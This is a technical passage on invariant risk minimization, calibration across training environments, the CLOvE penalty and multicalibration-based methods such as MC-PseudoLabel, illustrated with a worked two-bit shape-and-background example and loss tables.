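Kamath and colleagues show how much this matters by varying the error rates in the earlier problem with shape and background. The outcome Y is −1 or 1. X₁ (shape) and X₂ (background) are copies of Y with the sign flipped at rates α and β respectively, and only β changes between environments. At the earlier rates (α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training), the IRMv1 constraint selects the right predictor.

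Now let α be 0.1, and let β be 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. X₁ is right 90% of the time and X₂ 80% or 75%, so the stable clue is also the stronger one. Take a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and write a = 1 − 2α = 0.8 and b = 1 − 2β. The IRMv1 equation becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab · w₁w₂ = a · w₁ + b · w₂

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for the other leaves 2a · w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, in which case w₁ is 0 or 0.8. The other is

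w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331

Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, a co-author of the IRM paper. The last two solutions exist only if α is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so they didn't appear at α = 0.25.

The solution with w₂ = 0.331 has the lowest training risk of the four, so it is the exact solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. Its prediction always has the sign of X₁, and its magnitude is 0.956 when the two bits agree and 0.294 when they differ.

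When β = 0.2, both bits are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they agree in 74%. The true average of Y times the sign of X₁ when they agree is therefore (0.72 − 0.02)/0.74 = 0.946. The other true averages are calculated in the same way. The last column is the product of the share of cases, the prediction and the error (prediction minus true average).

| Environment | Bits | Share of cases | Prediction | True average | Weighted error |
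|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | agree | 74% | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.0069 |
| β = 0.2 | differ | 26% | 0.294 | 0.385 | −0.0069 |
| β = 0.25 | agree | 70% | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.0182 |
| β = 0.25 | differ | 30% | 0.294 | 0.500 | −0.0182 |

The predictor is slightly too confident when the bits agree and much too cautious when they differ. The larger error gets little weight because the prediction is small and the bits differ less often, so the weighted errors sum to zero in both environments. The predictor fails the calibration test, since cases with a prediction of 0.294 have an average outcome of 0.385 in one environment and 0.500 in the other.

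More environments of this kind would not help IRMv1. The equation is linear in b, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. At β = 0.9 the true averages are 0 when the bits agree and 0.976 when they differ, yet the predictions of 0.956 and 0.294 still satisfy the equation.

The next table gives the loss (half the squared error) of each predictor in training and in a new environment with β = 0.9.

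| Predictor | Bits agree | Bits differ | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Invariant predictor (X₁ only) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Exact IRMv1 solution | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the new environment, but that is its loss at β = 0.8.) The IRMv1 solution does worse than ERM because it puts more weight on the unstable clue, X₂ (0.331 against 0.246). As λ rises from zero, the solution moves smoothly from ERM towards this predictor, so a stronger penalty makes the problem worse. The same failure occurs with any number of training environments as long as their average β is below about 0.29, and a similar one occurs with logistic loss when α is below 0.077.

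However, all three non-trivial predictors have the sign of X₁, so someone who needs only a label would get 90% accuracy from any of them in every environment. The failure affects people who use the predictions as probabilities.

### Which predictors are calibrated

We can list every calibrated predictor in this problem. Each environment has six that change sign when both bits change sign. We describe each one by its prediction when the bits agree and its prediction when they differ.

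| What the predictor uses | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0.946 and 0.385 | 0.929 and 0.500 |
| Both bits, but 0 when they differ | 0.946 and 0 | 0.929 and 0 |
| Both bits, but 0 when they agree | 0 and 0.385 | 0 and 0.500 |
| X₂ only | 0.6 and −0.6 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| X₁ only | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Only the last two are the same in both environments, and choosing the one with the lower training loss gives X₁. The IRMv1 equation, by contrast, allows a curve of predictors in each environment, and the two curves can cross at predictors that are not invariant.

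Two environments are enough here because calibration carries over to linear combinations of environments, as Wald and colleagues point out. Every probability in the two-bit problem is linear in β, so the distribution at β = 0.9 is 14 times the one at β = 0.25 minus 13 times the one at β = 0.2. If the errors at a given prediction level average zero in both training environments, they also average zero in this combination.

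### Neural networks and sampling noise

Kamath and colleagues tested whether the failure occurs in practice. They trained 100 networks with IRMv1 and 100 with ERM on Colored MNIST with α = 0.1, using random settings. The two methods had about the same loss in the new environment, and for both, the network with the best training objective did about as badly as predicting zero. IRMv1 therefore lost the advantage it had at the original proportions, but it wasn't worse than ERM, whereas the exact solution is.

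A network that learns from images recognises digits imperfectly and may not reach the minimum of its objective, so its behaviour may differ from the exact solution's. The failure was clearer in a network with separate branches for digit and colour, which is closer to the two-bit problem. It was clearest when colour was the stable clue, and generally harder to see with logistic loss.

Sampling noise can break any condition that has to hold exactly. In the earlier example, half-point changes to three training environments left the zero predictor as the only solution of the IRMv1 constraint. Three environments give three equations for two weights, and after small random changes no useful predictor solves all three. Exact calibration also fails, because the average outcome given shape in the changed environments is 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498 instead of 0.5, and no prediction from shape matches all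 three.

Allowing a small tolerance solves this in the example. A prediction of 0.5 from shape is wrong by at most 0.01. The average outcome given colour is 0.79, 0.61 and 0.40 in the three environments, so any single prediction from colour is wrong by almost 0.2 in at least one of them. Kamath and colleagues propose a similar tolerance for IRM but leave open how to implement it. They also suggest that IRMv1 could work if λ grew slowly enough as the data increased.

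The tolerance can't be smaller than the noise. If outcomes of −1 and 1 average 0.5, the standard error over n cases is about 0.87/√n. Measuring the average to within 0.01 therefore takes about 7,500 cases at that prediction level in every environment.

### Calibration and invariance

Wald and colleagues call a predictor f invariant if cases with the same prediction have the same average outcome in every training environment where that prediction occurs. This is the original IRM constraint with f(X) in place of Φ(X). Because f(X) is a single number, the same values tend to recur in every environment.

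They prove that invariance and calibration in every environment are equivalent up to a relabelling of the predictions. If f is calibrated in every environment, the cases with prediction v have average outcome v in each one, so f is invariant. Conversely, if f is invariant, the cases with prediction v have the same average outcome in every environment. Replacing each v with that average gives a predictor that is calibrated in every environment and whose squared error is no higher than f's in any of them.

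The relabelling is necessary because a predictor can be miscalibrated in the same way in every environment. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that underestimates the outcome's probability by 10 percentage points in every environment. This predictor is invariant but not calibrated, and adding 0.1 to its predictions calibrates it while keeping it invariant.

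### The linear-Gaussian theorems

The equivalence covers only the training environments. For linear predictors and Gaussian inputs, Wald and colleagues also prove that a predictor calibrated in enough training environments does not rely on unstable features at all. Their setting is that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, except that features may be correlated. For a positive label, the stable features have mean μ_s and covariance Σ_s, and the d unstable features have mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ in environment i. The share of positive labels is the same in every environment.

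A linear classifier computes a score from weights w_s on the stable features and w_u on the unstable ones, and converts it to a probability. Given the label, the score is Gaussian, so the log-odds of a positive label rise linearly with the score. The slope is twice the ratio

(w_s · μ_s + w_u · μᵢ) / (w_sᵀ Σ_s w_s + w_uᵀ Σᵢ w_u)

If the classifier is calibrated in every environment, a given score means the same probability in all of them, so this ratio must also be the same in all of them. Each environment adds one equation. With more than 2d environments in general position, every solution has w_u = 0, and almost every set of more than 2d environments is in general position.

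If the unstable features are uncorrelated and have the same variance σᵢ² within each environment, d + 2 environments are enough. After rescaling the weights, the condition becomes

σᵢ² · ‖w_u‖² − μᵢ · w_u = c, with the same c in every environment

This is a linear equation in ‖w_u‖², the d entries of w_u, and c. With d + 2 independent equations, all of these unknowns must be zero. Wald and colleagues note that d + 2 environments is one more than IRM needs in this model, and suggest that minimising the risk removes an extra degree of freedom. Ten unstable features would need 12 environments in this special case and at least 21 in general. With fewer, a predictor that uses unstable features can still be calibrated in every training environment. In the earlier example with two unstable features, their sum had the same mean and variance in both training environments, so a classifier based on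 it could be calibrated in both.

A second theorem covers regression, where some inputs cause Y, the others are effects of Y, and the distribution of the causes shifts between environments. A calibrated predictor must get both the average and the variance of Y right. With d_c causes, d effects, and more environments than both d_c + 2 and d, such a predictor must put the causal weights on the causes and zero on the effects, except in degenerate cases. The theorem requires the noise in Y to have the same variance in every environment. In the three-variable example that variance doubles, so a calibrated predictor with a single estimate of the variance could not use X₁. With more than d_c + d + 1 environments, matching the averages is enough, except in degenerate cases such as when the average outcome is the same in every environment.

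Both theorems assume unlimited data, linear predictors and no hidden variables. Wald and colleagues describe them as motivation for using calibration in practice rather than a full justification.

### Choosing a model by its calibration

The cheapest of their three methods trains nothing new. A developer with several candidate models proceeds as follows:

1. Recalibrate each candidate on held-out data, since a badly calibrated model may need only a relabelling of its predictions.
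2. Discard the candidates whose accuracy on held-out training-environment data is below a chosen threshold.
3. Measure the calibration error of the rest in each environment, and pick the model with the lowest average.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin b) · | accuracy in b − average confidence in b |

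Wald and colleagues tried this on 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST by ERM, IRMv1 and their own penalty. Average ECE in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Choosing by held-out accuracy alone gave a network with 85% accuracy in training and 11% in the new environment. Choosing by ECE with an accuracy threshold just below 75% gave 65% in the new environment, but accuracy there fell sharply when the threshold was above 75%. The best invariant predictor has an accuracy of 75%, which a developer would not normally know.

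The threshold is essential. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to checkpoints, which are versions of one network saved during training. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday object images, the checkpoint with the lowest ECE was the untrained network in 94% of runs. An untrained network gives every class a similar low probability, and its predictions are correct about as often as that probability implies, so it is well calibrated, but its accuracy in the new environment averaged 2.6%.

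Liu and colleagues therefore considered only checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy, and ranked them by a mix of calibration error and log loss. Over 360 runs on two datasets, this slightly improved average calibration in new environments. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5, so the method may not affect accuracy. Individual runs varied much more. When they included the dataset on which they had developed the rule, 14% of all runs lost at least one point of accuracy.

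### Robust isotonic regression

The second method changes the predictions of a finished model. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction v by z(v), where z is the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on held-out data. Applied to pooled data, it can leave the model miscalibrated in individual environments. The robust version of Wald and colleagues minimises the squared error in the worst environment instead:

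minimise, over non-decreasing z, the largest value over e of Eᵉ[ (z(f(X)) − Y)² ]

The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. The method needs only the model's predictions and some held-out labels from each environment, but it does not guarantee calibration in every environment, as the two-bit problem shows. With α = 0.1, the error is higher at β = 0.25 than at β = 0.2, so the robust version returns the best predictions for β = 0.25, which are 0.929 and 0.500. These still depend on X₂, and the second is too high by 0.115 at β = 0.2.

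Because z is non-decreasing, it also can't correct a model that ranks cases by the wrong feature. At the original proportions (α = 0.25), ERM predicts 0.31 when only X₂ is positive and −0.31 when only X₁ is. A predictor based on X₁ has to reverse that order, which z can't do.

### The CLOvE penalty

The third method, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), penalises miscalibration during training. For case i, let pᵢ be the model's confidence in the label it prefers, and let cᵢ be 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong. With m cases from an environment, the penalty is

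(1/m²) · Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) · k(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs i and j

The kernel k is close to 1 when the two confidences are similar and smaller when they differ. If the model is overconfident at some level, most pairs of cases near that level have errors of the same sign and add to the penalty. If it is calibrated there, the positive and negative products cancel on average. CLOvE sums the penalties over the environments, multiplies the total by λ and adds the ordinary risk. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, the penalty is zero only if accuracy equals confidence at every level in every environment.

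This condition is slightly weaker than calibration, because it treats predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 as equally confident. Suppose half the cases get 0.8 and 90% of those are positive, while the other half get 0.2 and 30% of those are positive. The preferred labels are right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% overall, which matches the confidence of 0.8. The penalty is therefore zero, although both predictions are too low by 0.1.

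The penalty can also be very small for a predictor that is clearly miscalibrated. Wald and colleagues used the kernel exp(−2.5 · (pᵢ − pⱼ)²), which never falls below 0.53 because confidences lie between 0.5 and 1. With this kernel, the exact IRMv1 solution in the two-bit problem has a penalty of about 0.0007 over the two environments. The solution's total loss is 0.042 lower than that of the invariant predictor, so it also has a lower CLOvE objective unless λ is above about 60.

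Noise matters at this scale because the sum pairs each case with itself, which adds a positive amount even for a calibrated model. This amount is about 0.00018 per environment for the invariant predictor in a batch of 512 cases, twice the true penalty of the IRMv1 solution at β = 0.2. Larger batches reduce the problem, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. Wald and colleagues trained ERM and IRMv1 on the full dataset at once, but could not do so with this penalty, so they ran about ten times as many steps on batches of 512.

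On Colored MNIST, CLOvE worked best when colour was the stable clue and the digit the misleading one. Most of the 100 networks came close to the loss of the best invariant predictor, whereas the IRMv1 network with the lowest objective ended up near the faulty exact solution. When the digit was the stable clue and predicted the label 95% of the time, CLOvE had difficulty finding the invariant predictor, because the network misread digits about as often as the label broke the rule (5% of the time). At the original proportions, both methods found nearly invariant networks, but IRMv1 found more of them. Wald and colleagues had not tuned the range of settings for CLOvE.

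### Calibration as a measure of other methods

Yoshida and Naganuma used calibration to compare methods that were not designed for it. On Colored MNIST, raising the penalty weight λ in IRMv1 improved calibration in the new environment, where ERM was overconfident. On rotated digits and two collections of images, they stopped training the methods at similar accuracies and measured how much the expected calibration error (ECE) varied between environments. The variance for IRMv1 was more than twice that for ERM, but the variance for the version of IRM with an entropy penalty was lower than ERM's.

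Equal ECEs are only a rough sign of invariance, because ECE ignores the direction of errors. A model that is 10 points overconfident in one environment and 10 points underconfident in another has the same ECE in both. Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this problem by assuming that models are overconfident in every environment, which is common in large networks but not certain.

### Where calibration is not enough

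Like the other invariance conditions, calibration must be combined with a reward for accuracy, because a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is calibrated in every environment if that average is the same in all of them. If the average differs between environments, no constant is calibrated in all of them, but useful predictors may fail too. For example, no informative predictor based on the test is calibrated at both of the clinics described earlier.

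Measured calibration also depends on the amount of data. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of about 0.8 and each bin holds 100 cases, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between accuracy and confidence, so a small environment can look less calibrated than a large one. Calibration must also be measured on data separate from the training data, because a network large enough to fit every training label with full confidence has no calibration error on those labels, however unreliable it is elsewhere. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even in very simple settings, classifiers that fit the training data perfectly cannot satisfy invariance conditions of this kind. It also proposes an algorithm that gives up the perfect fit and is provably invariant in the same setting.

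Calibration in the training environments is little evidence of calibration in environments that differ from them in new ways. Even in the two-bit problem, where the guarantee extends to β = 0.9, the weights of 14 and −13 mean that calibration errors of up to 0.01 in each training environment, weighted by the share of cases, could become an error of 0.27 in the new one. Choosing between models, like training them, also requires some assumption about the target. Liu and colleagues prove that without one, no rule based only on source data always picks the most accurate checkpoint.

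## Multicalibration with groups that depend on the outcome

Checking calibration in every environment means comparing several datasets. Ordinary multicalibration audits a single dataset, and once a developer has pooled the environments, no grouping function h(x) can reveal that they disagree. The pooled regression f(x) = E[Y | X = x] passes every such audit, even if it is wrong in each environment, because its errors average zero at every x:

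E[ h(X) · (Y − f(X)) | X = x ] = h(x) · ( E[Y | X = x] − f(x) ) = 0

In the two-bit problem with its original proportions, shape (X₁) differs from the outcome in 25% of cases in every environment. Background (X₂) differs from it in a share β of cases, where β is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. The table uses an equal mix of the two training environments and multiplies every prediction and outcome by the sign of X₁, so each row covers both signs.

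| Predictor | Prediction | Average outcome, β = 0.1 | Average outcome, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, bits agree | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.846 |
| Pooled regression, bits differ | −0.308 | −0.500 | −0.143 |
| X₁ alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When both bits are 1, the pooled regression predicts 0.889, which is too low in one environment and too high in the other. The errors cancel when the environments are pooled. Predicting ±0.5 from X₁ is correct in both environments.

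### Weighting by inputs and outcome together

Wu and colleagues let the grouping function depend on the outcome as well, so that it becomes h(x, y). Their main choice is the density ratio of an environment e to the pool S:

h_e(x, y) = p_e(x, y) / p_S(x, y)

In the two-bit problem this ratio depends only on whether the background bit X₂ equals Y. For β = 0.1 it is 0.9/0.85 = 1.06 when they are equal and 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 when they aren't. The bits alone don't determine the ratio, so no h(x) could replace it.

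Weighting the pool by h_e turns it back into environment e. At a prediction level v,

E_S[ h_e(X, Y) · (Y − v) | f(X) = v ] = [ P_e(f = v) / P_S(f = v) ] · ( E_e[Y | f = v] − v )

The left side is an audit of the pooled data. The right side is the calibration error in environment e, multiplied by the ratio of the prediction's frequency there to its frequency in the pool. For the prediction 0.889, the right side is (0.70/0.675) × (0.929 − 0.889) = 0.041, so the pooled regression fails the audit. For predictions from X₁, the right side is zero.

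Wu and colleagues measure the failure by its average square over the predictions. A predictor f is multicalibrated on the pool, with tolerance α, if for every h in the class

K(f, h) = E_S[ ( E_S[ h(X, Y) · (Y − v) | f(X) = v ] )² ] ≤ α

where the outer average runs over the values v that f takes. Their theory uses outcomes between 0 and 1. On that scale, K is 0.0028 for the pooled regression and either environment's ratio.

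The paper's example uses the earlier three-variable model with the single grouping function h(x, y) = y − x₂. This function gives extra weight to cases where X₂ understates Y, so it represents an environment in which X₂ arises from Y differently. The best predictor f from both inputs relies on X₂ and is not multicalibrated. If the noise in Y has variance 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, the average of h · (Y − f) is 10/11 instead of 0. The predictor X₁ is multicalibrated because its error is the noise in Y, which is independent of the noise in X₂.

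### What a predictor gains by passing

Suppose H contains the density ratio of every target distribution P in some set, and f is multicalibrated for H on the source with tolerance α. Wu and colleagues prove that for every P in the set and every function g from predictions to predictions,

R_P(f) ≤ R_P(g∘f) + 2√α

Here R_P is the squared error on P, and g is a post-processing step that replaces each prediction v by g(v). The proof has two steps. By the identity above, f has an average absolute calibration error of at most √α on P. Now write g(v) as v + η(v), where η lies between −1 and 1, and expand the square:

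R_P(g∘f) = R_P(f) − 2 · E_P[ η(f) · (Y − f) ] + E_P[ η(f)² ] ≥ R_P(f) − 2√α

The middle term is at most twice the average absolute calibration error, and the last term cannot be negative. The bound is loose. For the pooled regression in the two-bit problem, it allows an improvement of 0.107 in either training environment, but the best post-processing achieves only about 0.003.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for covariate shift, which bounds the distance from the lowest possible risk on the target. A predictor that no post-processing can improve may still be far from optimal, as the squared errors in the two-bit problem show (with outcomes of −1 and 1 again):

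| Predictor | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.9, after the best post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor for that environment | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pooled regression | 0.33 | 1.97 | 0.32 |
| X₁ alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Predicting from X₁ has more than twice the lowest possible error in both environments. The zero predictor also meets the guarantee, although it is useless, because post-processing a constant only gives another constant. A predictor can be impossible to improve partly because it has discarded information. Someone who later obtains labelled data with β = 0.9 can post-process the pooled regression to reach the lowest possible error, because its four predictions still identify both bits. Post-processing cannot improve the predictor based on X₁, even with that data. The guarantee is valuable when no such data will arrive, since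 an error of 0.75 is then much better than 1.97.

### Equivalence with invariance

The condition that no post-processing improves f in any environment is the invariance condition of IRM, with f(X) itself as the representation. Wu and colleagues extend it to a general Φ. Let the pool be a mixture of the environments, let D be the smallest share that any environment has in it, and let H contain the density ratio of each environment to the pool. Call g∘Φ invariant within ε if, in every environment, its risk is at most ε above that of the best function of Φ. Then:

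- If g∘Φ is multicalibrated for H with tolerance α, and g gives different values of Φ different predictions, then g∘Φ is invariant within 2√α.
- If g∘Φ is invariant within α, then it is multicalibrated for H with tolerance √(α/D).

At α = 0 the two conditions are the same.

The requirement on g in the first statement ensures that Φ contains only information that can be recovered from the prediction. Without it, the predictor ±0.5, which depends only on X₁, could also be written with Φ as both bits and a g that ignores the second. That Φ is not invariant, because the best way to use both bits differs between the environments.

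D appears in the second statement because the proof by Wu and colleagues uses the fact that an environment's density ratio is at most one over its share of the pool. For squared loss, a direct calculation gives a tolerance of α/D, which is smaller than the one in the second statement whenever α is below D. An environment that supplies 1% of the pool can still multiply the error by up to 100.

Wald and colleagues had already proved that exact invariance amounts to calibration in every environment. For recorded environments, the density-ratio audit is the same test run on the pooled data. By Bayes' rule, h_e(x, y) equals P(e | x, y)/P(e), so weighting by it has the same effect as keeping only the cases from environment e. The new theorem adds tolerances. It also applies to targets defined only by an assumed density ratio, without a dataset, which makes it possible to work out which unseen targets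 a test covers.

### Which unseen targets the test covers

For a fixed predictor f, the functions h that it passes exactly form a linear space: if f passes h₁ and h₂, it passes every combination a · h₁ + b · h₂, because the audit is linear in h. Wu and colleagues identify this space for any calibrated f. It consists of all linear combinations of the density ratios of distributions on which post-processing cannot improve f. An equivalent condition in their appendix is easier to check. At each prediction level v,

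Cov( h(X, Y), Y | f(X) = v ) = 0

A calibrated predictor therefore passes h if, among cases with the same prediction, h is uncorrelated with the outcome.

For recorded environments, this means that a predictor that passes in training also passes on any target whose density is a linear combination of the training densities, as Wald and colleagues had noted for calibration. The weights must sum to 1 and can be negative, as long as the resulting density is never negative. The calculation below applies this to the two-bit problem, which Wu and colleagues do not do.

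With β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 in training, the density at β = 0.9 is −7 times the density at 0.1 plus 8 times the density at 0.2, since −7 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.2 = 0.9. The same combination of the two ratios gives the correct ratios for β = 0.9, which are 0.1/0.85 ≈ 0.12 when the background is right and 0.9/0.15 = 6 when it is wrong. A predictor that is exactly calibrated at 0.1 and 0.2 is therefore exactly calibrated at 0.9, and at every other β from 0 to 1.

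With real data, the calibration error in the target can grow with the weights. If the average absolute calibration error is at most ε in each training environment, then in the target it is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

| β in the target | Weight on β = 0.1 | Weight on β = 0.2 | Largest growth in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 4 | 7 |
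| 0.9 | −7 | 8 | 15 |

The fifteenfold growth at β = 0.9 is the worst case, but independent errors of equal size still grow by √(49 + 64), or nearly elevenfold, and undoing that takes over a hundred times as much data. The error grows much less when the training environments differ more. Training on β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 gives weights of −1 and 2 for β = 0.9, so the error grows at most threefold. A third environment at β = 0.3 would help only by adding data, because it is already a combination of the first two.

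The audits cover only targets that are combinations of the training environments, and in all of these shape is right in 75% of cases. In a target where shape is right in only 60%, the average outcome for X₁ = 1 is 0.2 but the prediction is still 0.5, and no one could have detected this from the training data. K environments span a family of at most K − 1 dimensions, and a new hospital's records are hardly ever an exact combination of the old hospitals' records. A good predictor will usually be stable on many more targets than these combinations. The predictor based on X₁, for example, remains stable under any change in how the background depends on shape and label. But the audits don't establish this wider stability, and another predictor might pass the same audits and fail on those extra targets.

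### Why one cannot simply add more groups

When H contains only functions of x, a developer can make it as large as the data allow, because E[Y | X] always passes. When H also contains functions of y, there may be no predictor that passes. Wu and colleagues give the example of a class with the constant 1 and h(x, y) = y. The constant requires E[Y | f = v] = v, and h requires E[Y² | f = v] = v · E[Y | f = v] = v². Together, these conditions make the variance of Y zero at every prediction, so no predictor passes unless the outcome has no noise.

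This example matters in practice because it includes label shift. Suppose 50% of outcomes are positive in the pool and 80% are positive in a target with the same P(X | Y). If outcomes are coded as −1 and 1, the density ratio is 1 + 0.6y, which equals 1.6 for positive cases and 0.4 for negative ones. A predictor that passes this ratio and the constant also passes h = y. So no predictor of a noisy outcome can be calibrated both in the pool and after the share of positive cases changes, as with the test at the two clinics.

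A developer also cannot combine full protection against covariate shift with invariance. To pass the audit for every function of the two bits, a predictor has to equal the pooled regression, which fails the audits for the environments' density ratios. No predictor passes both sets of audits, although each set can be passed alone. Enlarging H therefore does not extend universal adaptability to concept shift, and the developer has to decide which shifts to prepare for.

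Wu and colleagues describe the choice in terms of Φ. They split the functions that the predictor E[Y | Φ] passes into two parts. The first contains functions of Φ and y, and any predictor that passes all of them is at least as accurate on the source as E[Y | Φ]. The second contains the density ratios p(x | Φ, y)/p_S(x | Φ, y), which describe changes in the information that Φ discards. A predictor that passes all of these is invariant under such changes.

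If Φ selects some of the inputs, adding an input to it enlarges the set of functions of Φ that the predictor passes and shrinks the second part. When Φ keeps every input, the second part contains only constants, as there is no discarded information left to change. In the two-bit problem the choices are:

| What Φ keeps | Changes that E[Y given Φ] tolerates | Squared error in the pool |
|---|---|---|
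| Both bits | How often each pair of bits occurs | 0.44 |
| X₁ | How often each value of X₁ occurs, and how X₂ depends on X₁ and Y | 0.75 |
| Nothing | How both bits depend on Y, if the share of positive cases stays the same | 1.00 |

Protecting against changes in the background raises squared error by 0.31, and protecting against changes in both bits removes all predictive power. Across the rows, gaining one kind of protection also means losing another. If the bits agree in most cases in a new population, but the distribution of the outcome given both bits is unchanged, the predictor in the first row is still right. The predictor in the second row is wrong because the correct prediction from X₁ alone is now well above 0.5.

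### MC-PseudoLabel

Wu and colleagues turn the audits into an algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, which starts from a trained model (usually an ERM model) and corrects it. Before the first round, the user trains a classifier that guesses a case's environment from both x and y. Its outputs P(e | x, y) are the density ratios up to a constant, and every grouping function is a weighted sum of them. Each round then has four steps:

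1. Round the model's predictions to a limited number of levels.
2. Within each level, regress Y on the classifier's outputs by least squares. If the environments disagree at this level, the regression picks it up.
3. Use the fitted values as new labels, called pseudolabels. They depend on y, so they can't serve as predictions themselves.
4. Train the model again, from x alone, to predict the pseudolabels.

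The algorithm tracks the reduction in squared error that the regression in step 2 achieves over the model's rounded predictions. When this reduction stops shrinking, the algorithm returns the rounded model from before the last retraining. Only training uses the environment classifier, so the final model can predict new cases from x alone.

If the grouping functions don't depend on y, the pseudolabels are already functions of x, and the procedure is the boosting algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues, which lowers the squared error in every round. If they do depend on y, step 4 no longer guarantees this decrease, so the final model can have a higher training error than the first. It should have a higher error if the first model relied on an unstable input.

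The three-variable example shows the mechanism. Take a noise variance of σ² = 10, the grouping function y − x₂, unlimited data and no rounding. Suppose the current model is a · x₁ + b · x₂. Step 2 can use y − x₂ to remove the noise in x₂, so the pseudolabel is a multiple of a · x₁ + b · y. Step 4 has to replace y by its best prediction from both inputs, which gives x₂ only 10/11 of the weight and x₁ the rest. Each round therefore multiplies the share of weight on x₂ by 10/11:

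| Round | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best predictor from both inputs) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues prove convergence of this kind for jointly Gaussian data. If the grouping functions are linear and describe only changes in the inputs outside Φ, the model converges to E[Y | Φ], and the error is multiplied by a factor M each round. M is the fraction of the variance in Y remaining after accounting for Φ that the other inputs explain. If they explain none of it, one round is enough. The algorithm slows down as M approaches 1 and doesn't converge at M = 1, so it is slowest when the misleading inputs are most predictive. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent any function of x and that the user supplies suitable grouping functions. For grouping functions of Φ alone, convergence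 follows from the earlier boosting results. There is no proof for a neural network with an estimated environment classifier.

### The certificate

For any data, the result can be checked by how much the regression within levels lowers the squared error. If the drop is at most α/B, the returned model is multicalibrated, with tolerance α, for every grouping function in the class whose square never exceeds B. This is because a larger violation at some level would have allowed a larger drop in squared error, and least squares would have achieved it. The same calculation limits the number of corrections in MCBoost.

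The check is useful because the algorithm can get stuck, as it does on the two-bit problem when it starts from the pooled regression. That regression has a different prediction for each pair of bits, so within one level both bits are fixed, and whether the background is right depends only on Y. The classifier's outputs then take one value for Y = 1 and another for Y = −1, so the regression that uses them fits Y perfectly. The pseudolabels are therefore the original labels, and retraining gives back the pooled regression. The algorithm never reaches the multicalibrated predictor that exists for this problem, which predicts ±0.5 from X₁. The user can detect the failure because the gap stays as large as the model's whole squared error.

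Wu and colleagues restrict the algorithm to regression and leave classification to future work. The example suggests that classification is difficult partly because a binary outcome is easy to reconstruct from anything that depends on it. With a continuous outcome, two environments give only one non-constant function of y at each x, which usually can't reproduce y exactly.

In small samples the certificate is hard to use. According to the paper's appendix, the algorithm starts with ten equally wide levels and adds more as long as 90% of cases lie in levels with at least 30 cases. Fitting two coefficients to 30 cases lowers the squared error by about 2/30 of the noise variance by chance alone. If outcomes between 0 and 1 have a noise variance of 0.05, the gap is 0.0033 even for a perfectly calibrated model. For two environments of equal size, B is 4, so the certified tolerance is 0.013 and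 the model is only guaranteed to be invariant within 0.23, which is almost uninformative for squared errors on this scale.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, object to binned calibration measures because narrow bins are noisy, wide ones hide variation between predictions, and no width avoids both problems. Instead, they sort the cases by prediction, keep a running total of the differences between outcome and prediction, and take the range of that total. They do this for each subpopulation, scale each result by its expected noise and report the largest. Without the scaling, the measure was mostly noise in their experiments. They developed it for outcomes of 0 or 1 and for subpopulations that the user specifies. Recorded environments could serve as these subpopulations, so a developer could use the measure to check invariance on held-out data without relying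 on levels of 30 cases.

Wu and colleagues tracked MC-PseudoLabel on simulated data with nine inputs that cause Y and one, V, that Y causes. V is about 1.25 times Y in one training environment, 0.75 times Y in the other and −1 times Y in the test. At the start, the pseudolabels for the two environments differed clearly from the model's predictions, but after four rounds the difference had almost disappeared. The pseudolabels also became less correlated with V, which led the model to rely more on the nine causes. Most rival methods had a penalty weight that worked best only in a narrow range, and choosing a value in that range would have required test data. MC-PseudoLabel has no such weight, and its test error was about as low as the rivals' best at any setting. However, the simulation is close to the Gaussian case that the theory covers, and the model was linear.

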